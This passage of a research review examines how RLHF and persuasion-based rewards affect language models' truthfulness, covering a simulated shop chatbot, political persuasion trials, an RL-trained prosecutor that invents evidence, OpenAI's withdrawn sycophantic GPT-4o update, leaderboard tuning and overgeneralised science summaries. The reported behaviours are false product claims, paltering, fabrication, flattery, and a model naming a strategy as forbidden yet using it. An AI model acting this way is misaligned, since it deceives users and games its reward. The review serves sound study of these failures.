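In the reading task, the model usually had no way to know the right answer. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied models that had the facts and were talking to customers who didn't. The title refers to a 1986 essay by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to truth. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it, a bullshitter cares only about making the right impression, and what he says may happen to be true.

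The main test simulated a shop. The chatbot, Llama-3-8B, had a table of product features, while the customer could see only the prices and had to ask about everything else, such as whether a television had 8K resolution. The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios. In the chatbot's table, the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or had no entry for it. The researchers then counted how often the chatbot claimed that the product had the feature.

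| Feature in the chatbot's data | Claimed to be present before RLHF | Claimed to be present after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| no entry | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Training multiplied the odds of an unjustified "yes" by about 21 when the data had no entry for a feature and by about 16 when the data showed that the feature was absent. In the second case, the model usually contradicted correct information that it could read.

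Liang and colleagues also wanted to know whether the model had become confused about the facts or had stopped reporting them. They asked it multiple-choice questions about the products and treated the probability it gave to "true" as its belief, p. They then compared p with what it told the customer, y, which is 1 for a claim that the statement is true and 0 for a claim that it is false. The Bullshit Index is

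BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (mean p when y = 1 − mean p when y = 0) / σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here r is the correlation between belief and claim, σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and q is the share of claims that are "true". Suppose the model says "true" half the time, its average belief is 0.8 when it says "true" and 0.3 otherwise, and σ is 0.4. Then r is 0.625 and the index is 0.375. If training doesn't change the model's beliefs but makes it say "true" 80% of the time, and the averages become 0.57 and 0.47, r falls to 0.1 and the index rises to 0.9.

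A model that honestly repeats a mistaken belief scores low on this index, and so does a systematic liar, because the formula ignores the sign of r. RLHF raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Training mainly weakened the link between what the model would answer in a multiple-choice test and what it told customers. "Belief" here loosely means the probability of an answer's first token, and the comparison doesn't depend on the model having beliefs as people do.

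The paper also measures four kinds of misleading language, using another AI model as the judge. One kind, paltering, is the use of true statements to give a misleading impression, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks.

| Kind of language | Reported increase in the shop | Reported increase across other AI assistant roles | Reported increase on political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
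| empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| weasel words | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| paltering | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| unverified claims | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |

The models had trained in the shop setting, and the increases were much smaller elsewhere. Paltering also did more damage after RLHF. On a scale where buying an unsuitable product scores −1 and buying nothing scores 0, it lowered the customer's score by 0.89, up from 0.49 before training. Unverified claims were about as harmful after RLHF as before.

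People found it hard to agree on what counts as misleading language. In studies with 1,200 and 300 participants, agreement was only 0.03 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judge matched the majority verdict 70–90% of the time, but that is less reassuring because participants barely agreed with one another. The counts of false claims about products are more reliable because the researchers knew the correct answers.

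A bigger limitation is that no human rater took part in the training. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe in *RLHS* how they trained the models that *Machine Bullshit* later tested. Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and chose between two conversations before finding out whether the product was suitable. The chatbots learned from 10,000 of these choices. The experiment therefore measures what happens when a simulated customer rewards a pleasant conversation without knowing the outcome. Real customers might be more suspicious of a chatbot that says yes to everything.

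A study with 200 people suggests that users weren't suspicious enough. Those who used the RLHF-trained chatbot rated it 3.74 out of 5 right after the conversation, but 2.65 once they learned whether their purchases met the requirements. The regret rate was 64%, and on average they did worse than if they had bought nothing. The study compared this chatbot with one trained on feedback given after the outcome, not with the original model, so it can't show how much harm RLHF added.

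Training on one narrow task with a badly informed judge produced a chatbot that misled customers about products, but it barely changed results on general tests of hallucination (the tendency to make things up) and sycophancy. According to *RLHS*, Llama-3-8B's average score on one set of hallucination tests fell from 0.44 to 0.43 after RLHF, where higher is better, and its rate of sycophancy rose from 68.5% to 70.0%.

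### The "polite liar" argument

DeVilling (2025) goes further in *The Polite Liar*, arguing that indifference to truth follows from the way RLHF works. In one example, a chatbot with no access to shipping data is asked when a package will arrive and replies "within 3-5 business days". DeVilling argues that raters prefer fluent, complete answers and mark down admissions of ignorance. The reward therefore measures how satisfying an answer is, and "truth carries no gradient", meaning that training never pushes the model towards it. On this account, the model confidently invents answers without intending to deceive. Despite the paper's title, this would make it a bullshitter in Frankfurt's terms, not a liar.

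The argument is strongest where a rater can't check the answer. A rater who doesn't know when the package will arrive can't mark down a confident guess for being wrong. The simulated shop is close to this case, and the model there learned to say yes regardless of its data.

The claim that preference training teaches models to persuade rather than to be accurate is too strong as a general account of RLHF. A reward can favour truth without measuring it directly, because raters catch some errors and reject the answers that contain them. Sharma and colleagues analysed crowd workers' choices and found that truthful answers were more likely to be preferred. Preference training therefore pushes models towards truth to some extent, though often weakly.

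DeVilling's paper is conceptual and offers no new data. Its examples of invented answers don't show that RLHF is the cause, because models also invent answers before preference training. Before RLHF, Llama-3-8B claimed an unlisted feature in about a fifth of cases.

### Preference training that improved truthfulness

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports an early and influential case in which a model became much more truthful after preference training. OpenAI tested InstructGPT on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, the model it started from. Answers had to be informative so that a model couldn't do well by saying "I don't know" to everything.

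An appendix to *TruthfulQA* (2021), the paper that introduced the benchmark, also reports that InstructGPT and models from Anthropic made significant progress over the original GPT-3 but were still far from human performance. The paper's simple extrapolation suggests that an InstructGPT model with 10^20 parameters, hundreds of millions of times the size of GPT-3, would score 48%, compared with 95% for people.

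InstructGPT's gain over GPT-3 may not come entirely from preference training, because OpenAI first trained InstructGPT on worked examples and GPT-3 had no such training. OpenAI also told its raters to value truthfulness, which many studies of simple preferences don't do. InstructGPT still made up facts and accepted false premises. It also gave long, hedging answers to simple questions, which suggests that RLHF doesn't always reward confidence.

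InstructGPT's results are easier to reconcile with the other experiments if we ask who had access to the facts.

| Experiment | Could the model know the answer? | Could the reward reflect it? | What happened to truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| reading questions, original | rarely | hardly | almost no change |
| reading questions, repaired | yes | yes | accuracy rose |
| simulated shop | often | hardly | false claims rose sharply |
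| InstructGPT on TruthfulQA | often | partly | truthful answers roughly doubled |

The last row is partly a judgment, since nobody measured how many of the relevant errors InstructGPT's raters could catch. The experiments also differ in models, tasks and training methods, so the table can't prove that access to the facts explains the results. But it fits the theory that preference training hurts accuracy mainly when the reward for accuracy is weak.

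### Calibration after preference training

A model can get more answers right and still mislead people about how sure they should be. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Researchers often measure this with the expected calibration error: they group answers by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Another measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the probability a model gave and what happened, counted as 1 or 0.

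OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam before post-training, which included RLHF, and noticeably less so afterwards. The formula for the optimum of RLHF suggests one reason. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%. If the reward for the first answer is higher by 0.8 and β is 0.5, training multiplies its odds by about 5. The model then gives that answer a probability of 88%, although the answer is still right only 60% of the time.

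Calibration can worsen even if raters don't prefer confident answers. Suppose the reward is the chance that an answer is correct, 0.6 for the first answer and 0.4 for the second. With β at 0.1, the model's probability of giving the first answer rises from 60% to about 92%. The model becomes more accurate because it chooses the likelier answer more often, but its probabilities no longer match the chance that each answer is correct. Poor calibration after RLHF is therefore weak evidence that raters rewarded persuasion.

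DeVilling points out that a calibrated model can still mislead users through the wording of its answers. If a model gives 50 answers with 70% confidence and gets 35 right, its probabilities are perfectly calibrated. But if every reply reads "The answer is X", users don't see those probabilities and can't tell which answers to doubt.

Two recent experiments that measured something closer to what users see got different results. *Machine Bullshit* found that RLHF made models assert claims much more often, especially claims they gave a low probability. But in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, expressed confidence rose only when the researchers penalised long answers. The effect of preference training on confidence evidently depends on the reward and the task.

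Preference training could even make models too cautious. In *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, Schwarz (2026) describes forecasts by an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6. One question was whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. The agent estimated 1.34 million by multiplying the 1.1 million primary voters by 1.22, the historical ratio of general election turnout to primary turnout. It then called the ratio unstable and put the chance at only 25%, but more than two million people voted.

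In another case, the agent was asked whether the UN Security Council would adopt a ceasefire resolution without an American veto. It correctly described how this could happen but put the chance at 8%. The council then adopted one. Schwarz suggests that pressure during RLHF to avoid overconfidence could make models reluctant to state well-supported conclusions.

That explanation is speculation. The cases come from a review of 130 of the agent's worst forecasts, and any forecaster looks too cautious when judged only on unlikely events that happened. About one in twelve events that a well-calibrated agent considers 8% likely will occur. To test the explanation, researchers would need the agent's full set of forecasts and matching forecasts from the same model before preference training.

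## Training on users' and audiences' reactions

Paid raters judge which answer is better. A shop, a political campaign or a social media company may care only about how readers react, such as whether they buy, vote, click or change their minds. Developers can use these reactions as the reward. Training can then favour persuasive text even if nobody prefers it to accurate text, because the reward measures persuasion.

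In the worked example with four kinds of answer, this amounts to setting the reward for accuracy to zero, which cut accurate answers from 60% to 42%. With a real audience, the fall might be smaller. If people can spot false claims, or find true ones more convincing, a reward for changing their minds will favour accuracy to some extent.

### Rewarding belief change

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) reports the largest experiments on this question, which covered 19 language models and 707 political issues. The 76,977 participants were UK adults recruited through Prolific. Some took part more than once, so the total represents 42,357 different people. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked for two to ten turns with a model instructed to persuade them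 of a particular position, and rated their agreement again. The model's persuasive effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

The effects were partly durable. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36–42% of the immediate change.

To measure accuracy, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate. On a sample, the scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. By this measure, 81% of the claims were accurate.

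The researchers tried two ways of making models more persuasive, and also combined them. In the simpler one, they trained two Llama models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. In the other, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the participant's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

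This second method left the chatbot unchanged. Choosing the best of 12 drafts can make a given reply at most 12 times as likely as before, whereas reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit. The results may therefore understate the effect of full training on the same reward.

| Change | Models | Persuasive effect | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| reward model chooses each reply | two Llama models | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
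| imitation of persuasive conversations | two Llama models | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |
| newer version from OpenAI (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | GPT-4o | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

The reward model made the Llama models about a third more persuasive, from a starting effect of 7.3 points. It made the smaller model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Accuracy fell slightly.

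Imitation made the models more accurate without making them noticeably more persuasive, so training on successful persuasion evidently doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues' results don't show why accuracy improved, but some of the conversations came from GPT-4o, and the smaller Llama model may have learned more accurate information from them.

The comparison between the two versions of GPT-4o shows the largest drop in accuracy and is the hardest to interpret. The researchers treat the versions as equal in size and different only in the training OpenAI gave them after they had learned to predict text. But OpenAI has not published what changed, so the drop could come from human preferences, user feedback or something else. It is also the only row that compares two products trained for general use instead of models adapted for persuasion.

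### Accuracy lost through prompts

Hackenburg and colleagues also varied the instructions, and some of these reduced accuracy without any training. Each conversation used one of eight prompts. The basic one told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Six others told it to present facts and evidence, tell stories, point out that other people agreed, appeal to the listener's moral values, draw out the listener's views before arguing, or use techniques from parliamentary debates. The last let the model choose among all of these.

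The prompt for facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Appealing to moral values and drawing out the listener's views did worse than the basic prompt. However, the prompt for facts made several models less accurate:

| Model | Accurate claims with other prompts | Accurate claims with the prompt for facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 78% | 62% |
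| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

When prompted for facts, GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. At 62% accuracy, 25 claims would include roughly 15 or 16 true ones and 9 or 10 false ones. At 78% accuracy, 10 claims would include about eight true ones and two false ones. Participants given the fact-heavy conversations therefore received more true claims, but also many more false ones.

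The prompt for facts probably doesn't explain most of the 12.5-point gap in accuracy by which the March version of GPT-4o trailed the August version. If the eight prompts were equally common, it lowered the March version's average by only about two points.

Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasion. The reward model also increased the number of claims the Llama models made, but by only 1.15 per conversation. At the same rate, those extra claims would account for about 0.35 points of the models' 2.3-point gain. The reward model must have selected for something else too, unless the extra claims were unusually persuasive.

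False claims themselves didn't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, and its persuasive effect fell slightly, though not significantly. Across all the conditions, they found no evidence that more inaccurate claims meant more persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. Participants seem to have responded to how much information they got, and the models kept making claims after they ran short of accurate information.

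The effects of the prompts and other changes can add up. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. These moved participants by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. They contained 22.5 claims each, of which 30% (nearly seven) were inaccurate, while the average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate.

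### Sales, votes and likes from simulated audiences

Hackenburg and colleagues used real people's reactions but did not retrain the chatbot by reinforcement learning. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, changed the models' weights but used another language model as the audience. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics from Amazon descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles. The prompts told the models to stay truthful.

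GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people, who each read two competing messages, wrote their thoughts and chose one message. In the simpler training method, the researchers trained the model to imitate the message that the majority chose. The other method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's written thoughts, so that it could learn what had appealed to them.

The simulated readers saw only the messages. They couldn't check details such as whether a phone case was made of silicone, so their choices couldn't directly reward getting those details right. One trained model called a case "soft and flexible silicone" when the product description didn't mention silicone.

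The next table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is how far above 50% the trained model scored against its original version when both described the same product, candidate or event. The last column gives the share of messages about new products, candidates and events in which GPT-4o, as judge, found misrepresentation (for sales) or disinformation (for the other tasks).

| Task | Model | Gain with the audience | Messages judged false or misleading |
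|---|---|---|---|
| sales | Qwen | +0.5 points | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| sales | Llama | +5.9 points | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| elections | Qwen | +3.0 points | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| elections | Llama | +4.9 points | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| social media | Qwen | +7.5 points | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| social media | Llama | +2.4 points | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The paper reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media for Qwen, from about 17 false posts in 1,024 to about 49. But Llama's false posts became less common, even though its audience liked the new posts better.

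The sales result is weaker because Llama's count of misleading pitches rose from about 23 to 27, while the AI judge's counts for the original model's pitches ranged from 18 to 26 across repeated runs. The paper's summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The summary also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes for Llama with a 22.3% rise in election disinformation for Qwen.

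El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, education, income and similar traits instead of by biographies. Misrepresentation in sales still rose, by 18% on average. Disinformation rose by 9% on social media but did not change on average in elections. So some of the harm depended on how the researchers described the audience.

The researchers also tested the product descriptions with human participants, who preferred the trained Llama model's versions to the original ones in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the model's win rate with the simulated audience. This suggests that training on simulated customers can produce text that appeals to real ones. But the researchers didn't run this test for elections or social media, and a product description can become more attractive for reasons unrelated to its few false claims.

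Simulated users may be less realistic on social media. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared AI-written answers with 1.17 million real ones from Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. They ranked the real answers to each question by votes, then asked language models to write answers for different levels of engagement. For higher levels, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. Among the real answers, popularity was more closely associated with emotion and memorable wording, and was weakly negatively associated with explicit reasoning.

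A rule that Zhang and colleagues derived from the models' attempts did not help predict which real answers were popular (correlations between −0.04 and −0.10). The comparison is observational, and it mainly tests how models write for an audience, whereas El and Zou relied on the choices of a model acting as the audience. Still, a simulated audience may reward displays of evidence more than real users do. Training on real likes could therefore produce fewer invented facts, and more outrage or sentimentality, than these simulations suggest.

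### Invented evidence in court

Fabrication is easier to count when a model has a fixed list of facts to work from. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A language model acted as prosecutor and had three turns to persuade a juror to convict, using only the evidence provided. A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror and reported its probability of conviction after each turn.

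Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was

final probability of conviction − initial probability of conviction

A prosecutor could gain at most 0.9 with a stubborn juror, who started at 0.1. Over 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the gain rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller of the two main prosecutor models (4 billion parameters) and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger (8 billion). Fabricated claims also rose, from about one per trial to more than six. After training, the models fabricated something in nearly every trial with the stubborn juror. The smaller model did so in 73% of trials after training against a neutral juror, who started at 0.5.

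The models also invented more claims in situations they had not been trained on, when trying to persuade a buyer to view a house or a patient to eat better. The number of claims the larger model invented more than doubled.

Wei and colleagues then examined 8,800 attempts to see which of 42 persuasion strategies were associated with a higher final probability of conviction, adjusting for the strength of the case, the model and the type of prompt. Fabrication, misrepresentation and pressing the juror to change its belief were among the most successful, as were some legitimate strategies, such as logical argument. A model could therefore earn the reward without dishonesty, but the reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest ways of winning, so training reinforced any strategy that worked.

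This seems to conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that false claims didn't help. One possible reason is that their participants were people, and a model playing a juror may be easier to fool. Hackenburg and colleagues also held the total number of claims constant when comparing conditions, while Wei and colleagues' adjustments left it out. A prosecutor who invents evidence probably makes more claims overall, so fabrication could appear to work in court when the number of claims is what persuades the jurors.

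The prosecutor models did not always know that their fabrications were false. Wei and colleagues extracted invented claims from different stages of training and asked the models whether each one was a true fact about the case. Claims from later in training were easier to recognise as false, but later versions of the models were worse at recognising any given set of claims. They did worse still when asked mid-trial. In the simulated shop, training mainly made what the model told customers less consistent with what it would answer in a test. Here, training seems to have also damaged the model's ability to tell true from false.

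### What reduced the fabrication

Wei and colleagues tried four remedies. Before reinforcement learning, listing the acceptable and unacceptable strategies in the prompt reduced the number of unacceptable ones by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger one. Training on examples of honest persuasion, including some written by GPT-5.4-mini, helped more. But most of these gains disappeared during reinforcement learning when the reward was still belief change alone. In some cases, the model wrote in its reasoning that a strategy was forbidden but used it in its argument anyway.

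Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each kind of unacceptable strategy that an AI judge found in a trial:

reward = belief change − 0.3 × number of unacceptable strategies used

Such a strategy now pays only if it raises the probability of conviction by more than 0.3. After 200 training steps, the number of unacceptable strategies had fallen by more than half in both models. The best results came from combining the penalty and the list of strategies with GPT-5.4-mini's examples:

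| Training | Unacceptable strategies | Belief change |
|---|---|---|
| list and penalty, smaller model | −57% | +27% |
| list and penalty, larger model | −55% | +26% |
| list, penalty and GPT-5.4-mini's examples, smaller model | −72% | +31% |
| list, penalty and GPT-5.4-mini's examples, larger model | −61% | +49% |

The penalty also made the models somewhat less persuasive. Training without it had increased the belief change by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one.

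Factual accuracy improved less than the table suggests, because most of the reduction was in coercive strategies, such as threats or false claims of authority. Fabrication and other distortions were harder to remove. This may be partly because the formula penalizes each kind of strategy only once, so after inventing one piece of evidence, a prosecutor could invent five more without further penalty. Penalizing each false claim would fix this, but Wei and colleagues didn't test it.

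The same AI model also played the juror, applied the penalty and measured the results. Some of the improvement could therefore come from prosecutors learning which dishonest arguments the model failed to detect. An independent judge, preferably human, would give a better estimate.

The fourth remedy was to train the models to detect fabrications. They became almost perfect at it but still used unacceptable strategies nearly as often as before. Better knowledge of the facts won't make a model more honest if training still rewards it for winning, however it wins.

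### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The clearest public case of user feedback affecting a commercial model is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. OpenAI described what happened in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and, in more detail, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

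OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data. It had also added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the clicks had probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

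A simple calculation shows how a modest new reward could have this effect. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.4 lower than a candid one, while users' clicks score it 1.0 higher. If the clicks have weight w in the total and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer's advantage is

−0.4 × (1 − w) + 1.0 × w = −0.4 + 1.4w

The advantage becomes positive once w exceeds about 0.29. With β at 0.1, the odds of flattery are multiplied by 0.3 when w is 0.2 and by 2.5 when w is 0.35. These numbers are invented, but they show why developers might not notice a problem until a small increase in w makes flattery more likely rather than less.

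OpenAI's checks before release didn't catch the model's sycophancy. The results of its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

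The company concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It said it would test for sycophancy before releases, treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, and give more weight to testers' impressions.

OpenAI published no experiment that removed only the user feedback, so its explanation is an informed judgment. It also gave no figures on factual accuracy. A model can flatter someone's business plan without saying anything false, although a model that validates mistaken beliefs will often mislead. The update came about a month after the March version of GPT-4o that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, so it doesn't explain that version's false claims.

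### Public votes on leaderboards

Developers also compete for votes on public leaderboards. The best known is Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, which uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn visitors' votes into ratings. A language model can therefore raise its rating by giving more accurate answers or more appealing ones.

In August 2024, the site's researchers published a correction called style control. It adds the differences in style between two answers to the prediction:

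P(A beats B) = σ(rating of A − rating of B + γ × difference in style)

The style terms cover length and formatting such as headings, bold text and lists, and γ measures how much each affects votes. Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. LMArena made the corrected ranking its default in 2025.

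Style control doesn't account for whether an answer is true. It may take away credit a model deserves when its answers are longer because they include more relevant facts. It also doesn't measure confidence, so a model that wins votes by sounding certain keeps that advantage. Ferrara and colleagues' proof implies that votes alone can't determine how much credit either model should get.

In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 with a score that put its Maverick model second on LMArena's leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes. The score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had optimised for conversation, and which wrote long, chatty replies full of emojis. The version that Meta released to the public ranked far lower when LMArena added it. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and updated its policies. The episode is evidence that tuning for votes can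 greatly change a model's style and rank. Nobody measured whether the experimental version was also less accurate.

### How much applies to paid raters

The persuasion experiments rewarded models for belief change, sales or convictions, so being accurate earned a reward only when it helped the model persuade. In ordinary preference training, paid raters usually have instructions to judge quality. The votes that Sharma and colleagues analysed also favoured truthful answers, so they did not reward persuasion alone.

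Many of the models also had instructions to persuade. A user who asks about vitamin C hasn't asked for the strongest case in its favour, so a chatbot has less reason to give many arguments for one side.

Even so, preference training could favor persuasion over accuracy without any rater valuing persuasion. If raters treat many specific claims as a sign of thoroughness, training will encourage models to make more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that accuracy may then fall because the model runs out of things it knows. The remedy in that case would be to check claims before rewarding an answer for them, and persuading raters to resist confident prose would achieve little.

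Researchers could measure how much raters reward persuasion by giving the same pairs of answers to two groups. Raters would choose the better answer in each pair, while other readers would report their beliefs before and after reading one of the two. Fact-checkers would identify the pairs whose answers were equally accurate. If raters mostly chose the answer in those pairs that changed readers' beliefs more, they would be rewarding persuasion. A cheaper version would score the answers in an existing preference dataset with a reward model trained to predict belief change, like the one Hackenburg and colleagues built, and count how often the chosen answer scored higher.

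## Science and climate communication

A summary of a scientific study can mislead by overstating the findings, even if nothing in it is made up. If a trial finds that vitamin C slightly shortened colds in 200 marathon runners, "Vitamin C shortens colds" claims more than the trial showed, even if other trials support it. Most of the experiments described so far counted false claims. Research on science writing examines another part of factual accuracy, whether a claim is stronger than its evidence.

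### How models broaden research findings

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries by 10 language models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Llama and DeepSeek. The models summarised abstracts (the short overviews at the top of research papers) in 4,300 cases and full medical articles in the other 600. The researchers recorded whether each text contained at least one of three kinds of broad conclusion:

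| Kind | Narrow version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|
| generic | most runners in the trial had shorter colds | runners have shorter colds |
| present tense | vitamin C shortened colds | vitamin C shortens colds |
| action-guiding | vitamin C shortened colds | people should take vitamin C |

A summary overgeneralised if it contained a broad conclusion and the original text did not. Whether the broad conclusion was true didn't matter.

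One abstract reported a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. Llama 3.3 summarised its conclusion like this:

| | Abstract | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| result | "was superior to placebo" at controlling blood sugar | "is an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar |
| patients | youths with type 2 diabetes, with or without metformin or basal insulin | youths with type 2 diabetes |
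| dose | 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week | not mentioned |
| duration | 26 weeks | not mentioned |
| body mass index | no effect | not mentioned |

A doctor who read only the summary wouldn't know that the trial lasted half a year or that it compared the drug with a placebo. The summary uses the word "safe", which nothing in the abstract's concluding sentence matches, and "treatment option" comes close to a recommendation. Yet the summary reads well and may be true, so a rater without the abstract would have no reason to mark it down.

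The next table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion, and how many of the models' summaries of them did. The last column gives the results when the prompt also told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| original abstracts | 20 | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
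| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries by medical experts from NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for clinicians. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Because this is a ratio of odds, broad conclusions were less than 4.85 times as common. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained one, for instance, about 68% of the models' would have. The ratio ranged from about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo to about 29 for DeepSeek. The experts' summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles in this respect, but they were written by specialists for other specialists. Press offices and marketing departments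 have more reason to exaggerate findings, and a comparison with their summaries might have shown a smaller gap.

None of the Claude models' summaries differed significantly from the original abstracts in how many broad conclusions they contained. For Claude 2, the counts were almost identical, at 19 and 20. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closer to a significant difference. Its summaries contained twice as many broad conclusions as the abstracts and only one fewer than those of ChatGPT-4.5, which the paper lists among six models that overgeneralised. The p-value was 0.064 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5, so only ChatGPT-4.5 met the customary cutoff of 0.05. Neither met the stricter cutoff of 0.025 that Peters and Chin-Yee had set for this analysis.

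Asking for accuracy multiplied the odds of a broad conclusion by 1.90 (1.11 to 3.26) across the models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an exception. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to how people think of something more when told not to, though they stress that they haven't tested the idea. Summary length is another possible explanation. A summary counted as broad if it made even one broad claim, and the analysis didn't adjust for length, so a model that responded to a request for accuracy by writing more would look less accurate. For example, if each sentence about results had a 20% chance of being broad, a summary with two sentences about results would count as broad 36% of the time, and one with five would count 67% of the time.

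### Whether a broader claim is a mistake

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, psychologist Matt Grawitch objects that the study measures departures from the wording of abstracts, not exaggeration. He argues that abstracts in leading medical journals are unusually restrained, while readers expect some interpretation in a summary. He also points out that papers' discussion sections routinely generalise further than the models did.

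Some of the published examples support him. In one, DeepSeek's summary of an abstract changed the finding that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with a lower incidence of certain cancers to "is associated". That would mislead few readers. By the same standard, "vitamin C does not prevent colds" overgeneralises from any single trial, although many trials together may justify it.

Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad claims can be warranted, but they reply that someone who asks only for a summary of a text should get what the text says. This matters because, as in the dulaglutide example, a reader can't restore a missing time limit by interpreting the sentence generously.

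Abstracts may also be a more lenient standard than Grawitch assumes. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had an open model from OpenAI rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Except in the social sciences and humanities, authors usually stated the result more strongly in their abstracts and conclusions than in their discussions. If so, a summary that claims more than a medical abstract exceeds one of the strongest statements in the paper. However, language models may judge the strength of scientific claims differently from people.

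Grawitch also tried the study's three prompts on the study itself, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the overgeneralisations did not reliably appear. He calls this anecdotal, and one paper is far too little to show that newer models have stopped broadening claims. However, the published figures cover only models from 2025 and earlier.

### How readers and models interpret generic claims

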